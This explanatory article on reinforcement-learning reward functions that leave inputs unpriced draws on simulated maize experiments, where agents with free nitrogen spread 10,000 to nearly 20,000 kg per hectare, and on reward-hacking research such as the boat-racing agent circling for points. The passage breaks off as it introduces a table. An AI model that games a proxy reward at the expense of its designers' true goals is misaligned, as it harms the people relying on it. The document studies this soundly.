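# Reward functions that leave an input unpriced, and how reinforcement-learning agents come to overuse it

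## How a reward function puts a price on every input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high score. A formula called the reward function scores each step. In many tasks, the agent uses up something to get its result, such as fertiliser on a farm, insulin in a patient or electricity in a data centre. Anything used up this way is an input. A reward function can subtract a penalty for each unit of an input, but if it doesn't, the agent gains nothing by using less.

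An agent that fertilizes maize, for example, reads the state of the field each morning (rain, soil moisture, number of leaves on the plants) and takes an action, such as spreading 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare or none. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Each day the agent also receives a reward, a single number. If nitrogen costs $0.79 per kilogram and maize sells for $0.158 per kilogram, spreading 40 kg brings a reward of −$31.60, a day without spreading brings zero, and a harvest of 10,000 kg brings $1,580. The period from planting to harvest is one episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which is $1,422 if the agent spread nitrogen five times. Training repeats the season many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy towards a higher return.

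All of this assumes that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of one number over time, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, calls the reward hypothesis. The chapter also warns designers to reward the result they want, not the steps they expect to lead to it. A chess agent that earns points for taking pieces may find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Charging for fertiliser is consistent with this advice because the money spent is part of the result.

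Most agents also discount later rewards. In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on simulated maize with a discount factor of 0.99 a day, so a dollar due tomorrow counts for 99 cents today, and a dollar due in 120 days counts for about 30 cents. Early fertiliser is therefore effectively more expensive than its nominal price, because the agent is charged for it at once but rewarded for the harvest months later.

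### Weights as prices

The reward that Tao and colleagues used has four weights:

reward = w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen − w₃ × water − w₄ × leached nitrate

The yield term counts only on harvest day. Leached nitrate is nitrogen that water carries out of the soil, often into rivers. In the version that represents the farm's profit, w₁ is 0.158 and w₂ is 0.79, both based on approximate market prices in dollars per kilogram.

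Each weight acts as a price. The nitrogen weight, 0.79, is five times the maize weight, 0.158, so another kilogram of nitrogen is worth spreading only if it adds at least 5 kg of maize. Only the ratios between weights affect how policies rank, so multiplying all four weights by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. One variant of the reward sets w₂ to zero, which makes nitrogen free, just as deleting the nitrogen term from the formula would. The profit version sets w₄ to zero, so it charges the agent for nitrogen but not for pollution.

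If a reward function gives an input zero weight, the agent learns the same behavior whether the designer chose that zero or overlooked the input. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) notes that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way.

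A reward function can also include an input but give it an odd weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) works out the trade-offs implied by nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do would be acceptable, by the paper's rough estimate. Presumably nobody chose that trade-off deliberately. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in one currency. There is a precedent for this even with deaths, since the US Department of Transportation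 used a figure of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

The crop case is unusually clear because farm inputs have market prices, though those prices change. Michigan State University's *Evaluating nitrogen rates for corn with high fertilizer prices* (2026) reports that a pound of nitrogen from urea cost 0.20 times as much as a bushel of maize in spring 2026. A bushel weighs 56 pounds, so a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as about 11 kg of maize, more than double the ratio in the simulated farm. The university advises applying less nitrogen at such a ratio.

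### The best dose at three prices

The following field is invented, and its agent does not discount. Yield in kilograms per hectare depends on the nitrogen dose N, also in kilograms per hectare:

yield = 4000 + 50N − 0.1N²

The first kilogram of nitrogen adds almost 50 kg of maize. Each further kilogram adds less, because the extra yield per kilogram at dose N is 50 − 0.2N (the derivative of the curve). The agent's return is highest where that extra yield just covers the price of the nitrogen. With nitrogen at $0.79 and maize at $0.158, the price is 5 kg of maize:

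50 − 0.2N = 5, so N = 225

Doubling the price of nitrogen raises the right-hand side to 10 and lowers the best dose to 200. If nitrogen is free, the right-hand side is 0 and the best dose is 250, which is the dose with the highest yield.

Agronomists use the same rule. Field Crop News' *Understanding MERN (Most Economic Rate of Nitrogen) for Corn* applies it to a 2012 trial near Ilderton, Ontario, where the most profitable nitrogen rate was 127 pounds an acre at ten-year average prices and 116 when nitrogen became 50% more expensive relative to corn. Setting the nitrogen price to zero in the published formula gives about 149 pounds an acre.

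A wrong price changes the dose much more than the yield. In the invented field, going from 200 kg to 250 kg means 25% more nitrogen for 2.5% more maize. *Nitrogen for Corn* (Ferguson, Balboa and colleagues, 2025) describes a real Nebraska field where the most profitable dose ranged from 82 to 152 pounds an acre depending on the price ratio, while yield at those doses stayed between 248 and 256 bushels. Someone who judged a policy by its harvest would hardly notice that the price of nitrogen was wrong. The error could still affect the river, since *Nitrogen for Corn* also reports that nitrogen losses rise significantly when growers fertilise for maximum yield instead of maximum profit.

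### When more nitrogen does nothing

The invented curve has a convenient flaw. Above 250 kg it bends down, so that even an agent with free nitrogen loses yield by going further. Real response curves often rise and then go flat, as Field Crop News notes. So let the invented yield stay at 10,250 kg for every dose above 250. The return per hectare, in dollars, then looks like this:

| Nitrogen dose (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Return, nitrogen at $0.79 | Return, nitrogen at $1.58 | Return, nitrogen free |
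|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 1,422.0 | 1,264.0 | 1,580.0 |
| 225 | 10,187.5 | 1,431.9 | 1,254.1 | 1,609.6 |
| 250 | 10,250 | 1,422.0 | 1,224.5 | 1,619.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,250 | 829.5 | 39.5 | 1,619.5 |

The last column shows two kinds of overuse. Paid overuse is use beyond the sensible amount that still brings the agent a little more reward. Going from 225 to 250 kg, for example, earns the agent another $9.90, although the extra nitrogen really costs $19.75. Amodei and colleagues had this kind in mind when they warned that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". Indifferent overuse is further use that leaves the agent's reward unchanged, such as going from 250 to 1,000 kg, which costs the farmer $592.50.

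Anyone with the yield curve can compute the size of paid overuse in advance, but the theory can't predict the size of indifferent overuse, because 250, 1,000 and 10,000 kg are all optimal and the reward doesn't discourage any of them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) mentions in passing that a problem can have more than one optimal policy. Here there are a great many, and which one the agent learns depends on something other than the reward, such as the random numbers the training started from or small errors in the agent's estimate of what each action is worth.

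It does not follow that the agent will land on a moderate dose half the time. Tao and colleagues let their agent apply 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare each day. Suppose the crop already has all the nitrogen it can use and a hundred days remain. An agent picking among those five doses at random would spread 80 kg a day on average, or 8,000 kg by harvest. Most of the tied policies are wasteful ones, simply because there are many more ways to spread too much than to stop. (In simulation with nitrogen free, the trained policy of Tao and colleagues applied 19,920 kg in Florida, against 200 kg with nitrogen priced.)

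A price affects the two kinds of overuse very differently. For the invented agent, a charge of one cent per kilogram makes every dose above 250 strictly worse than 250, so the indifferent overuse ought to disappear. The same charge barely changes the paid overuse, lowering the best dose only from 250 to about 249.7. Removing the paid overuse takes the full price of $0.79 per kilogram. These results assume a perfect optimiser, and a real agent may not detect a difference of a few cents in a return of $1,600.

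A cap can limit an agent's use of an input just as a price can. If nitrogen is free but a rule forbids using more than 200 kg, the agent uses 200 kg, the same amount it would use if there were no rule and nitrogen cost $1.58. That figure is the cap's shadow price, the price at which the agent would choose to use exactly the capped amount.

Ties like this also occur outside farming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring systems for language models that give different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally.

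### All or nothing

In the invented field, the best doses are moderate because the yield curve bends. If the curve were straight, every kilogram of nitrogen would add the same amount of maize, say 20 kg worth $3.16, however much was already on the field. At a nitrogen price of $0.79 per kilogram, each kilogram would gain $2.37, so the agent would spread as much as its actions allow. It would do the same at $3.00 but spread none at $3.17, and at exactly $3.16 all doses would be equally good. When both the benefit and the charge are straight lines, a designer who gradually raises the price will see no response until the price reaches the benefit per kilogram, beyond which use drops to zero.

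Control engineers call this pattern bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive it for a machine whose action a can take any value from −1 (full force one way) to 1 (full force the other way), where the machine's motion responds to a in a straight line. At each moment the best action maximises

k × a − c(a)

Here k is the value of a little more force over the rest of the run, and c(a) is the penalty for using it. Without a penalty, the expression is linear in a, so the best action is full force in the direction given by the sign of k. If k is zero, Seyde and colleagues list the best action as "undetermined", which corresponds to the flat part of the maize curve. A penalty proportional to the amount of force adds a third option, doing nothing, which is best when k is between −1 and 1. A penalty that grows with the square of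 the force generally yields intermediate actions, because each further unit of force adds a larger penalty than the last.

Trained agents mostly behave this way. Seyde and colleagues took standard simulated robot tasks and compared agents free to choose any force with agents restricted to the two extremes. The restricted agents did about as well on most tasks, and the free ones tended to drift to the extremes anyway. One exception was a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. Its reward penalizes force, and the free agent used full force for the swing and almost none once the pole was up. However, penalties on force also made the free agents explore less.

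Using as much of an input as possible is not always overuse. Spreading the maximum amount of nitrogen would be right if each kilogram brought in $3.16 of maize at any dose and cost $0.79 with all its side effects counted. In most of the simulated robot tasks, nobody pays for the electricity, but Seyde and colleagues point out that energy and wear affect the choice on a physical robot.

### Proxies, hacking and externalities

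A reward function with a missing price is one example of a proxy reward that differs from the true reward. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the formula on which the agent trains. In the invented field, the return with nitrogen at $0.79 is the true reward and the return with nitrogen free is the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, in which a boat-racing game awarded points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race.

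The formal definitions of hacking treat the two kinds of overuse differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first one, which calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Overuse that the proxy rewards meets this definition, because the proxy ranks 250 kg above 225 and the true reward ranks it below. The step from 250 to 1,000 kg does not, because the proxy scores the two doses equally, and a tie is not a reversal. If every available dose were 250 kg or more, the two rewards would count as unhackable, even though the agent could still choose a dose large enough to bankrupt the farm.

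*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses another test, under which hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human practice. If the base is a cautious farmer who spreads 150 kg and makes $1,343, an agent that spreads 250 kg and makes $1,422 passes despite its overuse, while one that spreads 1,000 kg and makes $829.50 fails. This test seems more useful for unpriced inputs because it catches severe overuse, but it depends heavily on whose practice serves as the base.

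Goodhart's law is the usual name for the wider pattern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Karwowski and colleagues looked for the effect in small artificial problems with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training optimized the proxy more strongly. The same happens with free nitrogen, where the proxy and the true reward rise together up to 225 kg, then diverge as the true reward falls. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) uses a proof to examine how far the two can diverge when an objective omits some of the quantities people care about.

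Economists call the missing price an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price leaves out. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) gives the standard example of a polluter who counts only private costs and so produces too much. It also gives the remedy proposed by the economist Arthur Pigou, a tax equal to the harm. Amodei and colleagues made the same connection when they described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. An agent's position is more extreme in one respect, because a polluting firm still pays for its own fertiliser, while the agent's reward counts only what someone has written into the formula.

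## Maize in simulation with free fertiliser or free water

Tao and colleagues trained agents on the same simulated maize fields with five versions of the reward. In two versions, they deliberately set one price to zero, making either water or nitrogen fertiliser free. They call these extreme cases and included them to show how far an agent's strategy depends on the reward's weights. The field, the weather and the learning method stay the same while one price changes, so a very large change in how much water or fertiliser an agent uses probably comes from the price.

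### The field and the agent

The Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer (DSSAT), one of the two most widely used crop models, simulates the maize. It uses the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions to calculate daily crop growth and track the water and nitrogen in the ground, as *Simulating nitrogen management impacts on maize production in the U.S. Midwest* describes. Users normally set a whole season's fertiliser and irrigation in advance, but an add-on called Gym-DSSAT lets a program observe the simulated field and decide each day.

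The two simulated fields are in Florida, with 1982 weather, and near Zaragoza, Spain, with 1995 weather. Tao and colleagues also simulated ordinary farming practice at both sites. For Florida, they used 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare in four doses, based on a production guide for farmers there. For Zaragoza, they used 250 kg per hectare in three doses, with 16 mm of water every three days, based on surveys of local farmers.

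Each day the agent picks one of 25 combinations of five nitrogen doses (0 to 160 kg per hectare in steps of 40) and five amounts of water (0 to 24 litres per square metre in steps of 6, where one litre per square metre is a layer one millimetre deep). The Florida season lasts about 160 days (Balderas, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management*). An agent that always chose the maximum would apply about 25,600 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 3,840 litres of water per square metre over the season.

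Tao and colleagues used a learning method called a deep Q-network. A neural network looks at the state of the field and estimates, for each of the 25 actions, the return that would follow if the agent took that action now and acted well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, to find out what other actions lead to. The program stores every simulated day, draws stored days at random, and moves the estimate for the action taken towards this target:

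target = that day's reward + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next day

The agent receives income from the harvest on the last day of the season, and this income gradually feeds into its value estimates for earlier days, back to the day of planting.

The network received 28 variables, including the nitrogen applied so far, the nitrate leached so far and an index of the plants' nitrogen deficiency. An agent that over-fertilised could therefore observe how much nitrogen it had applied, but its reward included no penalty for applying more.

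The reward has the four weights introduced earlier. The profit version uses the maize and nitrogen prices already given and charges $1.10 per hectare for each L/m² of water. Three variants each change one price, setting water to zero, nitrogen to zero, or nitrogen to $1.58. The remaining version weights yield at 0.2 and nitrogen and water at 1 each, and subtracts 5 for every kilogram of leached nitrate.

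### What free inputs did in Florida

Tao and colleagues picked one trained policy per reward and ran it for a season. The profits below are calculated at normal prices, regardless of the prices used in training.

| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit at normal prices ($/ha) | Return under its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 | – |
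| Normal prices | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 | 1,619 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | −14,139 | 1,598 |
| Doubled nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 | 1,272 |
| Charge for leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 | 1,651 |

The agent trained with normal input prices earned about $440 more than it would have by following the farmers' guide. Using less water saved $301, using less nitrogen saved $126, and extra maize added only $13. The learning method could therefore find savings when the reward included input prices.

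With water free, the agent applied 612 L/m² more than its normal-price counterpart and harvested 392 kg more maize, worth $62. At the normal price, the extra water would cost $673. This looks like paid overuse, since the agent earned $62 more by its own reward while a farmer who followed its policy would be $611 worse off. The extra water produced about ten cents' worth of maize per L/m² on average, so charging roughly a tenth of the normal price would have cancelled the gain. Some of the water may have added no maize, which the average would not show.

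The free-water agent used less than a fifth of the water it could have used, probably because it still had to pay for nitrogen. Draining water carries nitrate out of the soil, so beyond some point more water would have required more fertiliser or reduced yield. Leaching did rise, from 36 kg to 59 kg.

The agent with free nitrogen faced no comparable constraint. It applied 19,920 kg per hectare over the season and harvested only 13 kg more maize than the normal-price agent. The extra maize is worth $2, while the extra nitrogen would cost $15,579. Supplying the season's nitrogen as urea, which is 46% nitrogen, would take 43 tonnes per hectare, or more than 4 kg per square metre. About 6.2 tonnes of nitrate per hectare leached out of the soil.

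One printed figure hides how little the agent gained. The results table gives 1,538 as the return that the normal-price policy would earn with nitrogen free, which would put the free-nitrogen agent $60 ahead. The formula gives a different number:

0.158 × 10,852 − 1.1 × 120 = 1,582.6

Presumably someone swapped the last two digits of 1,583. The true lead is about $15, and $13 of it comes from using 12 L/m² less water. A nitrogen charge of a tenth of a cent per kilogram would have made the normal-price policy the better one.

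### Zaragoza and the doubled price

The pattern was the same but smaller at the drier Spanish site. When nitrogen was free, the agent used 10,640 kg per hectare instead of 240. Its yield rose by 149 kg, to 10,626 kg, and it used 6 L/m² less water, so its reward rose by $30. At normal prices it would have lost $7,083.

With water free, the Zaragoza agent applied 1,068 L/m² instead of 330 and harvested 446 kg more maize. Local farmers' practice yielded slightly more, 10,990 kg against the agent's 10,923, with only 752 L/m² of water, though it also used 50 kg more nitrogen. At least the last 300 L/m² the agent applied therefore look wasted, even under a reward that counts only the harvest and the cost of nitrogen.

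Doubling the nitrogen price had a modest effect by comparison. The agent cut its nitrogen from 200 kg to 160 kg in Florida and from 240 kg to 120 kg in Zaragoza. In Florida, its new policy saved $83 on nitrogen and water but gave up $78 of maize, so at the doubled price it earned only $5 more than the normal-price policy would have. In Zaragoza it earned $45 more.

Doubling the price of nitrogen reduced its use by a fifth at one site and by half at the other, while setting the price to zero multiplied use by 100 at the first site and by 44 at the second. An ordinary yield curve explains the reductions well enough. Extrapolating to a price of zero from the agents' response to moderate price changes would have predicted a few hundred kilograms at most.

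### The same experiment with language models

Researchers from the same group repeated the experiment twice with a different kind of network. In *The New Agronomists* (2024), a small language model, DistilBERT, receives the state of the field as sentences, and a few further layers turn its output into estimates for the same 25 actions. In *CROPS*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024) gave DistilBERT the bare numbers, hid some of them at random and trained it to predict the missing values as well as manage the crop. Both systems are deep Q-networks that contain a language model, and both were trained with the same prices as before.

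The table compares agents that paid for nitrogen (left of each arrow) with agents that got it free (right). The last column comes from the formula with nitrogen at zero.

| Agents | Site | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Yield (kg/ha) | Return with nitrogen free ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Florida | 200 → 19,920 | 120 → 108 | 10,852 → 10,865 | 1,583 → 1,598 |
| *The New Agronomists* | Florida | 160 → 10,000 | 192 → 264 | 11,402 → 13,152 | 1,590 → 1,788 |
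| Wu and colleagues | Florida | 200 → 10,120 | 186 → 144 | 12,281 → 13,789 | 1,736 → 2,020 |
| Tao and colleagues | Zaragoza | 240 → 10,640 | 330 → 324 | 10,477 → 10,626 | 1,292 → 1,323 |
| *The New Agronomists* | Zaragoza | 160 → 10,000 | 354 → 342 | 10,806 → 10,903 | 1,318 → 1,347 |
| Wu and colleagues | Zaragoza | 200 → 10,000 | 210 → 338 | 10,989 → 10,989 | 1,505 → 1,364 |

(For its normal-price agent in Florida, *The New Agronomists* prints 122 kg of nitrogen. No combination of 40 kg steps adds up to 122, and the printed returns fit 160.)

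All six agents with free nitrogen used at least 10,000 kg, so the overuse was not specific to one network. The extra nitrogen did not always increase the harvest. In Florida, both language-model agents harvested over 1,500 kg more maize with free nitrogen than with priced nitrogen, a gain worth far more than the $2 of the original experiment. In Zaragoza, Wu and colleagues' agent harvested 10,989 kg with 10,000 kg of nitrogen, the same amount its counterpart harvested with 200 kg. It also scored $141 lower than its counterpart under its own reward function, because it used more water to grow the same crop.

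That last case is the clearest example of indifferent overuse in these papers. The agents seem to have reached a yield ceiling, since Zaragoza farmers' practice gives 10,990 kg, and another 9,800 kg of nitrogen changed neither the harvest nor the score. The same happened with free water in Zaragoza, where Wu and colleagues' agent applied 1,021 L/m², five times as much as the agent whose reward included a water price, and also harvested 10,989 kg.

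If nitrogen were priced at three cents per kilogram, less than a twentieth of the normal price, each of the six free-nitrogen policies would earn less than the normal-price policy it is compared with, even where its yield was higher.

Three of the four language-model totals are exactly 10,000 kg. The printed returns show that this figure isn't rounded, and neither paper explains it. One possible explanation is an unreported limit in the software, although the fourth agent went slightly above 10,000 kg.

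### How the simulator handles 20 tonnes of nitrogen

A real maize crop would probably not yield 10,865 kg with 43 tonnes of urea. Fertiliser is a salt or turns into salts in the soil, and high concentrations of salts keep roots from taking up water. The simulated crop was unharmed, so it is unclear what DSSAT calculates at such doses.

*Nitrogen Components*, a chapter of documentation for an older version of CERES, the family of models that includes DSSAT's maize model, describes the nitrogen routines in detail. For the crop, these cover nitrogen uptake and how nitrogen deficiency affects growth. A model built around deficiency limits how much fertiliser can help, because once the plants have all the nitrogen they need, there is no deficiency left to reduce.

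Simulations with CERES models at ordinary doses do show such a ceiling. Liben (2021) ran the maize model for 30 seasons in several growing regions of Ethiopia, at seven nitrogen levels 25 kg apart, and in every region the yield rose along a curve, then levelled off. *Optimizing Nitrogen Fertilization to Enhance Productivity and Profitability of Upland Rice* reports a similar plateau with the rice model. Yields were still rising in a straight line at 90 kg per hectare, the highest dose in its field trials, but they levelled off from 150 or 180 kg in simulations that extended the range to 240 kg. Simulated maize yields don't always level off within the doses tested, though. In a dissertation at the University of Georgia, Orfanou found that higher fertiliser rates kept raising the simulated yield while lowering efficiency.

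These researchers used the models with doses of a few hundred kilograms at most. An agent that spreads 19,920 kg is dozens of times beyond that range, and nobody seems to have checked what happens to a crop at that dose.

The leaching figures rest on a simple rule. For each layer of soil, *Nitrogen Components* gives

share of nitrate that moves down = water draining out ÷ (water in the layer + water draining out)

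If a layer holds 30 mm of water and another 10 mm drains through it, a quarter of its nitrate moves to the layer below. This share is the same however much nitrate there is, because the rule assumes that all of it dissolves immediately in all the water. That assumption is reasonable for 200 kg but a guess for 20 tonnes, so the 6,205 kg of leached nitrate in Florida should be treated as a sign of severe pollution rather than a measurement.

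The rule also explains an odd result in Zaragoza, where the agent spread 10,640 kg and the table lists zero leaching. Nitrate leaches only when water drains out of the bottom of the soil. A crop of that size takes up a few hundred kilograms at most, so most of the nitrogen presumably stayed in the ground or escaped as gas. The next heavy rain could wash out whatever was left, but the episode ends at harvest, so later leaching doesn't affect the agent's reward.

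Other assumptions in the chapter fit human farmers better than this agent. The older model accepts up to ten fertiliser applications per season, but spreading 19,920 kg at the maximum dose takes at least 125 days. It also leaves out ammonia lost to the air, on the assumption that good fertiliser practice keeps such losses small, though the version Tao and colleagues used does track ammonia. Designers wrote crop models for people who pay for fertiliser, so they had little reason to work out how a field responds to a hundred times too much.

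### Gain, chance or a flaw in the model

The tables don't show why the totals are so high. The extra nitrogen may have slightly increased the simulated maize yield, and the agents may have learned this. Or it may have added nothing, and the dose resulted from errors in the networks' estimates. The simulator may also reward huge doses in a way that a real field would not. More than one of these explanations could be true, for example if the first few hundred kilograms increased the yield and the rest did not.

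The best evidence for a real gain comes from Florida, where the two language-model agents harvested 1,750 kg and 1,508 kg more with free nitrogen. But differences of about that size also occur without extra nitrogen. The normal-price agents of Tao and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues both used 200 kg of nitrogen in Florida, and their yields differ by 1,429 kg. Wu and colleagues' free-water agent harvested 13,417 kg with 160 kg of nitrogen, more than the free-nitrogen agent in *The New Agronomists* harvested with 10,000 kg. When and how the agents watered probably matters a good deal. The papers might also have used slightly different simulator settings, which would make comparisons between them unreliable.

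Luck in training adds more uncertainty. In *The New Agronomists*, the agent trained with a charge for leaching earned $1,590 at normal prices in Florida, while the agent trained on those prices earned $1,464. A perfect learner would do at least as well as any other agent on the reward it trained on, so chance in training and selection can change a result by at least $126. That is more than the free-nitrogen agent's $15 lead in the original experiment. In *The New Agronomists*, the advantage of free nitrogen shrinks from $197 to $71 if the comparison uses the higher-earning of the two priced agents.

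Chance errors in the agent's estimates for equally good doses explain the size of the totals fairly well. Once the soil holds all the nitrogen the crop can use, every dose earns the same reward, so the agent picks the one that its errors make look best. Networks tend to give similar estimates for similar days, so the same error can lead the agent to pick the same dose for weeks.

The agent's exploration makes this worse. Three days of random doses, at 80 kg a day on average, add up to more nitrogen than the normal-price policy uses in a season. Nearly everything the agent sees early in training therefore comes from a saturated field. A price would still let the agent learn from each wasted dose, because the charge arrives the same day, but without one the only signal is a faint one in the harvest. The 13 kg of maize that separate the two Florida policies are worth $2 at harvest and, after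 160 days of discounting, about 40 cents at planting. A network is unlikely to detect that difference reliably in a return of several hundred dollars.

An agent choosing doses at random for 160 days would use about 12,800 kg. The three Florida agents used 19,920, 10,000 and 10,120 kg, an average of 13,347 kg. Three results are too few to prove much, but their average is about what we would expect from agents indifferent to the dose. An agent that had found a real benefit in the largest dose should have used closer to 25,600 kg.

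Tao and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times, so they may already have the data to tell whether the agents were indifferent to how much nitrogen they used or were chasing a gain. If they were indifferent, the nitrogen totals in the free-nitrogen runs should vary widely while the returns stay close together, whereas the totals should cluster if the agents were chasing a gain. The published results include only the selected policy. Another test would be to run the simulator once with the free-nitrogen agent's watering schedule but with 300 kg of fertiliser applied at sensible times, to see whether the yield falls.

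The farmer's fertiliser bill is ruinous either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for the remedy, because a token price can be enough only when the agent's reward is the same with or without the extra fertiliser.

### Agents that learned to apply nothing

Charging for an input doesn't guarantee that an agent will use a sensible amount either. Of the 28 variables, a farmer could readily observe only 12, such as rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and the growth stage of the plants. When Tao and colleagues trained agents on those 12 alone, with the same deep Q-network and normal prices, every agent learned to apply no nitrogen and no water on any day of the season. Changing the network size, learning rate and batch size did not help.

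The likely reason is the reverse of the one above. An agent that acts at random for a season spends about $10,100 on nitrogen and $2,100 on water to grow maize worth perhaps $1,700. Almost any cut in spending improves its return, so it learns most quickly to stop spending. To do better, it must then discover that a few doses on the right days increase its return months later. With fewer variables to identify those days, the agent seems never to have discovered this.

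An agent could still farm well without the missing information. Tao and colleagues trained another network to copy the actions of their successful agents while looking only at the 12 observable variables, a method called imitation learning. The copy earned $1,408 in Florida, compared with $1,425 for the original, and slightly more than the original in Zaragoza. So a good policy using only those 12 variables existed, but trial and error had failed to find it.

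Balderas and colleagues saw a similar failure with proximal policy optimization, another common training method. They used the same profit weights on the Florida field but generated new weather for every season. In 1,000 test seasons, the agent applied nitrogen only in the first few days after planting and never irrigated. It earned $257 on average, compared with $176 for doing nothing and $692 for a fixed schedule based on the original 1982 field experiment. This agent did not discount later rewards, so discounting can't be the whole explanation for such underuse. Balderas and colleagues suspect that the training settings were badly chosen. When the same method managed only irrigation, under a different reward, it did apply water and slightly outperformed the fixed schedule.

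These agents earned less than they could have, but they avoided large losses. In Balderas and colleagues' tests at normal prices, the policy of applying next to nothing still made a small profit, while the free-nitrogen policy would have lost $14,139 per hectare in a season.

### One policy, one year of weather

The figure of 19,920 kg describes one policy that Tao and colleagues selected for one season's weather. They warn that the policies they evaluated may not be the best from training. Even the agents trained on the full set of prices did not always score highest on their own reward. In Florida, the agent trained with a charge for leaching scored 1,651 on the reward that included it, while the normal-price agent, trained without that charge, scored 1,673.

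Fixed weather probably makes the priced policies look better than they are, too. An agent that trains on the Florida season of 1982 can learn when it rained in 1982. With new weather each season, Balderas and colleagues' deep Q-network earned $595 on average, about $100 less than the fixed schedule. Tao and colleagues tested one of their imitation policies with errors in its readings of weather, soil moisture and leaf area, and its average profit fell by 15.8%, to $1,185. They did not publish a similar test for the free-input policies. No one had tried the policies on a real field, although they planned trials with crop scientists at the University of Illinois.

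Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, kept the prices of $0.158, $0.79 and $1.10 as reward weights, kept the same 25 actions, and added an unspecified penalty for leaching. Yang trained each kind of agent five times and published averages. An ordinary deep Q-network averaged 1,283 in Florida, well below the 1,425 of Tao and colleagues' selected policy, which is another hint of how much selection can matter. The yields and the yield per kilogram of nitrogen imply that Yang's own agents used about 200 kg of nitrogen in Florida and 190 kg in Zaragoza. So with nitrogen priced, a newer method with a larger language model still used amounts close to those of 2022. Yang did not test a free input, and states that field trials are still essential before anyone deploys such a system.

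Judging by the spring 2026 prices that Michigan State University reported, the doubled-price scenario, in which a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 10 kg of maize, is now closer to what farmers pay than the normal-price scenario is.

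## Putting the damage from nitrogen into the reward

An agent that pays the market price for nitrogen still pays nothing for the harm the nitrogen does once the crop can no longer reach it. That harm includes leaching and emissions of nitrous oxide, a potent greenhouse gas that soil bacteria make from some of the nitrogen. Researchers have tried to include this harm in the reward by raising the price of each kilogram, charging for losses, rewarding efficient use or capping the total. The charge for leached nitrate that Tao and colleagues tried in Florida did not reduce leaching, but other designs have had clearer effects, some of them unwanted.

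### A higher price per kilogram

Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, described a program of that name in which an agent decides once a week how much nitrogen to give simulated winter wheat in the Netherlands. The reward for each week is

reward = grain growth − grain growth without fertiliser − β × nitrogen

All three quantities are weights per hectare, so β is the number of kilograms of wheat the reward deducts per kilogram of nitrogen. The middle term comes from a second simulation of the same season without fertiliser. It removes much of the variation caused by weather from the score, and because the agent can't affect it, it doesn't change which policy is best.

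Overweg and colleagues estimated that a β of about 1 matches Dutch prices and that reducing environmental damage requires a higher value. With β at 10, their agent scored higher than the usual practice of three 60 kg doses in three of four test years. In *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models* (2023), Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues kept β at 10 but put the value that matches market prices at 2.

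Both market values look low compared with the simulated Florida farm, where a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of maize. This may be because the papers compare wheat with a kilogram of fertiliser, while the simulator counts only the nitrogen, which makes up 46% of urea and less of many other products. If so, the market value of β is at least twice as high as stated, and a β of 10 includes a smaller charge for environmental damage than it seems to.

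At that price, Kallenberg and colleagues' agent still used a median of 180 kg per hectare and harvested 8.8 tonnes. Neither paper trained an agent at the market price for comparison, but Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) did in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*. They trained agents with four different rewards on one simulated wheat field near Lelystad. The table gives medians over 39 years of weather.

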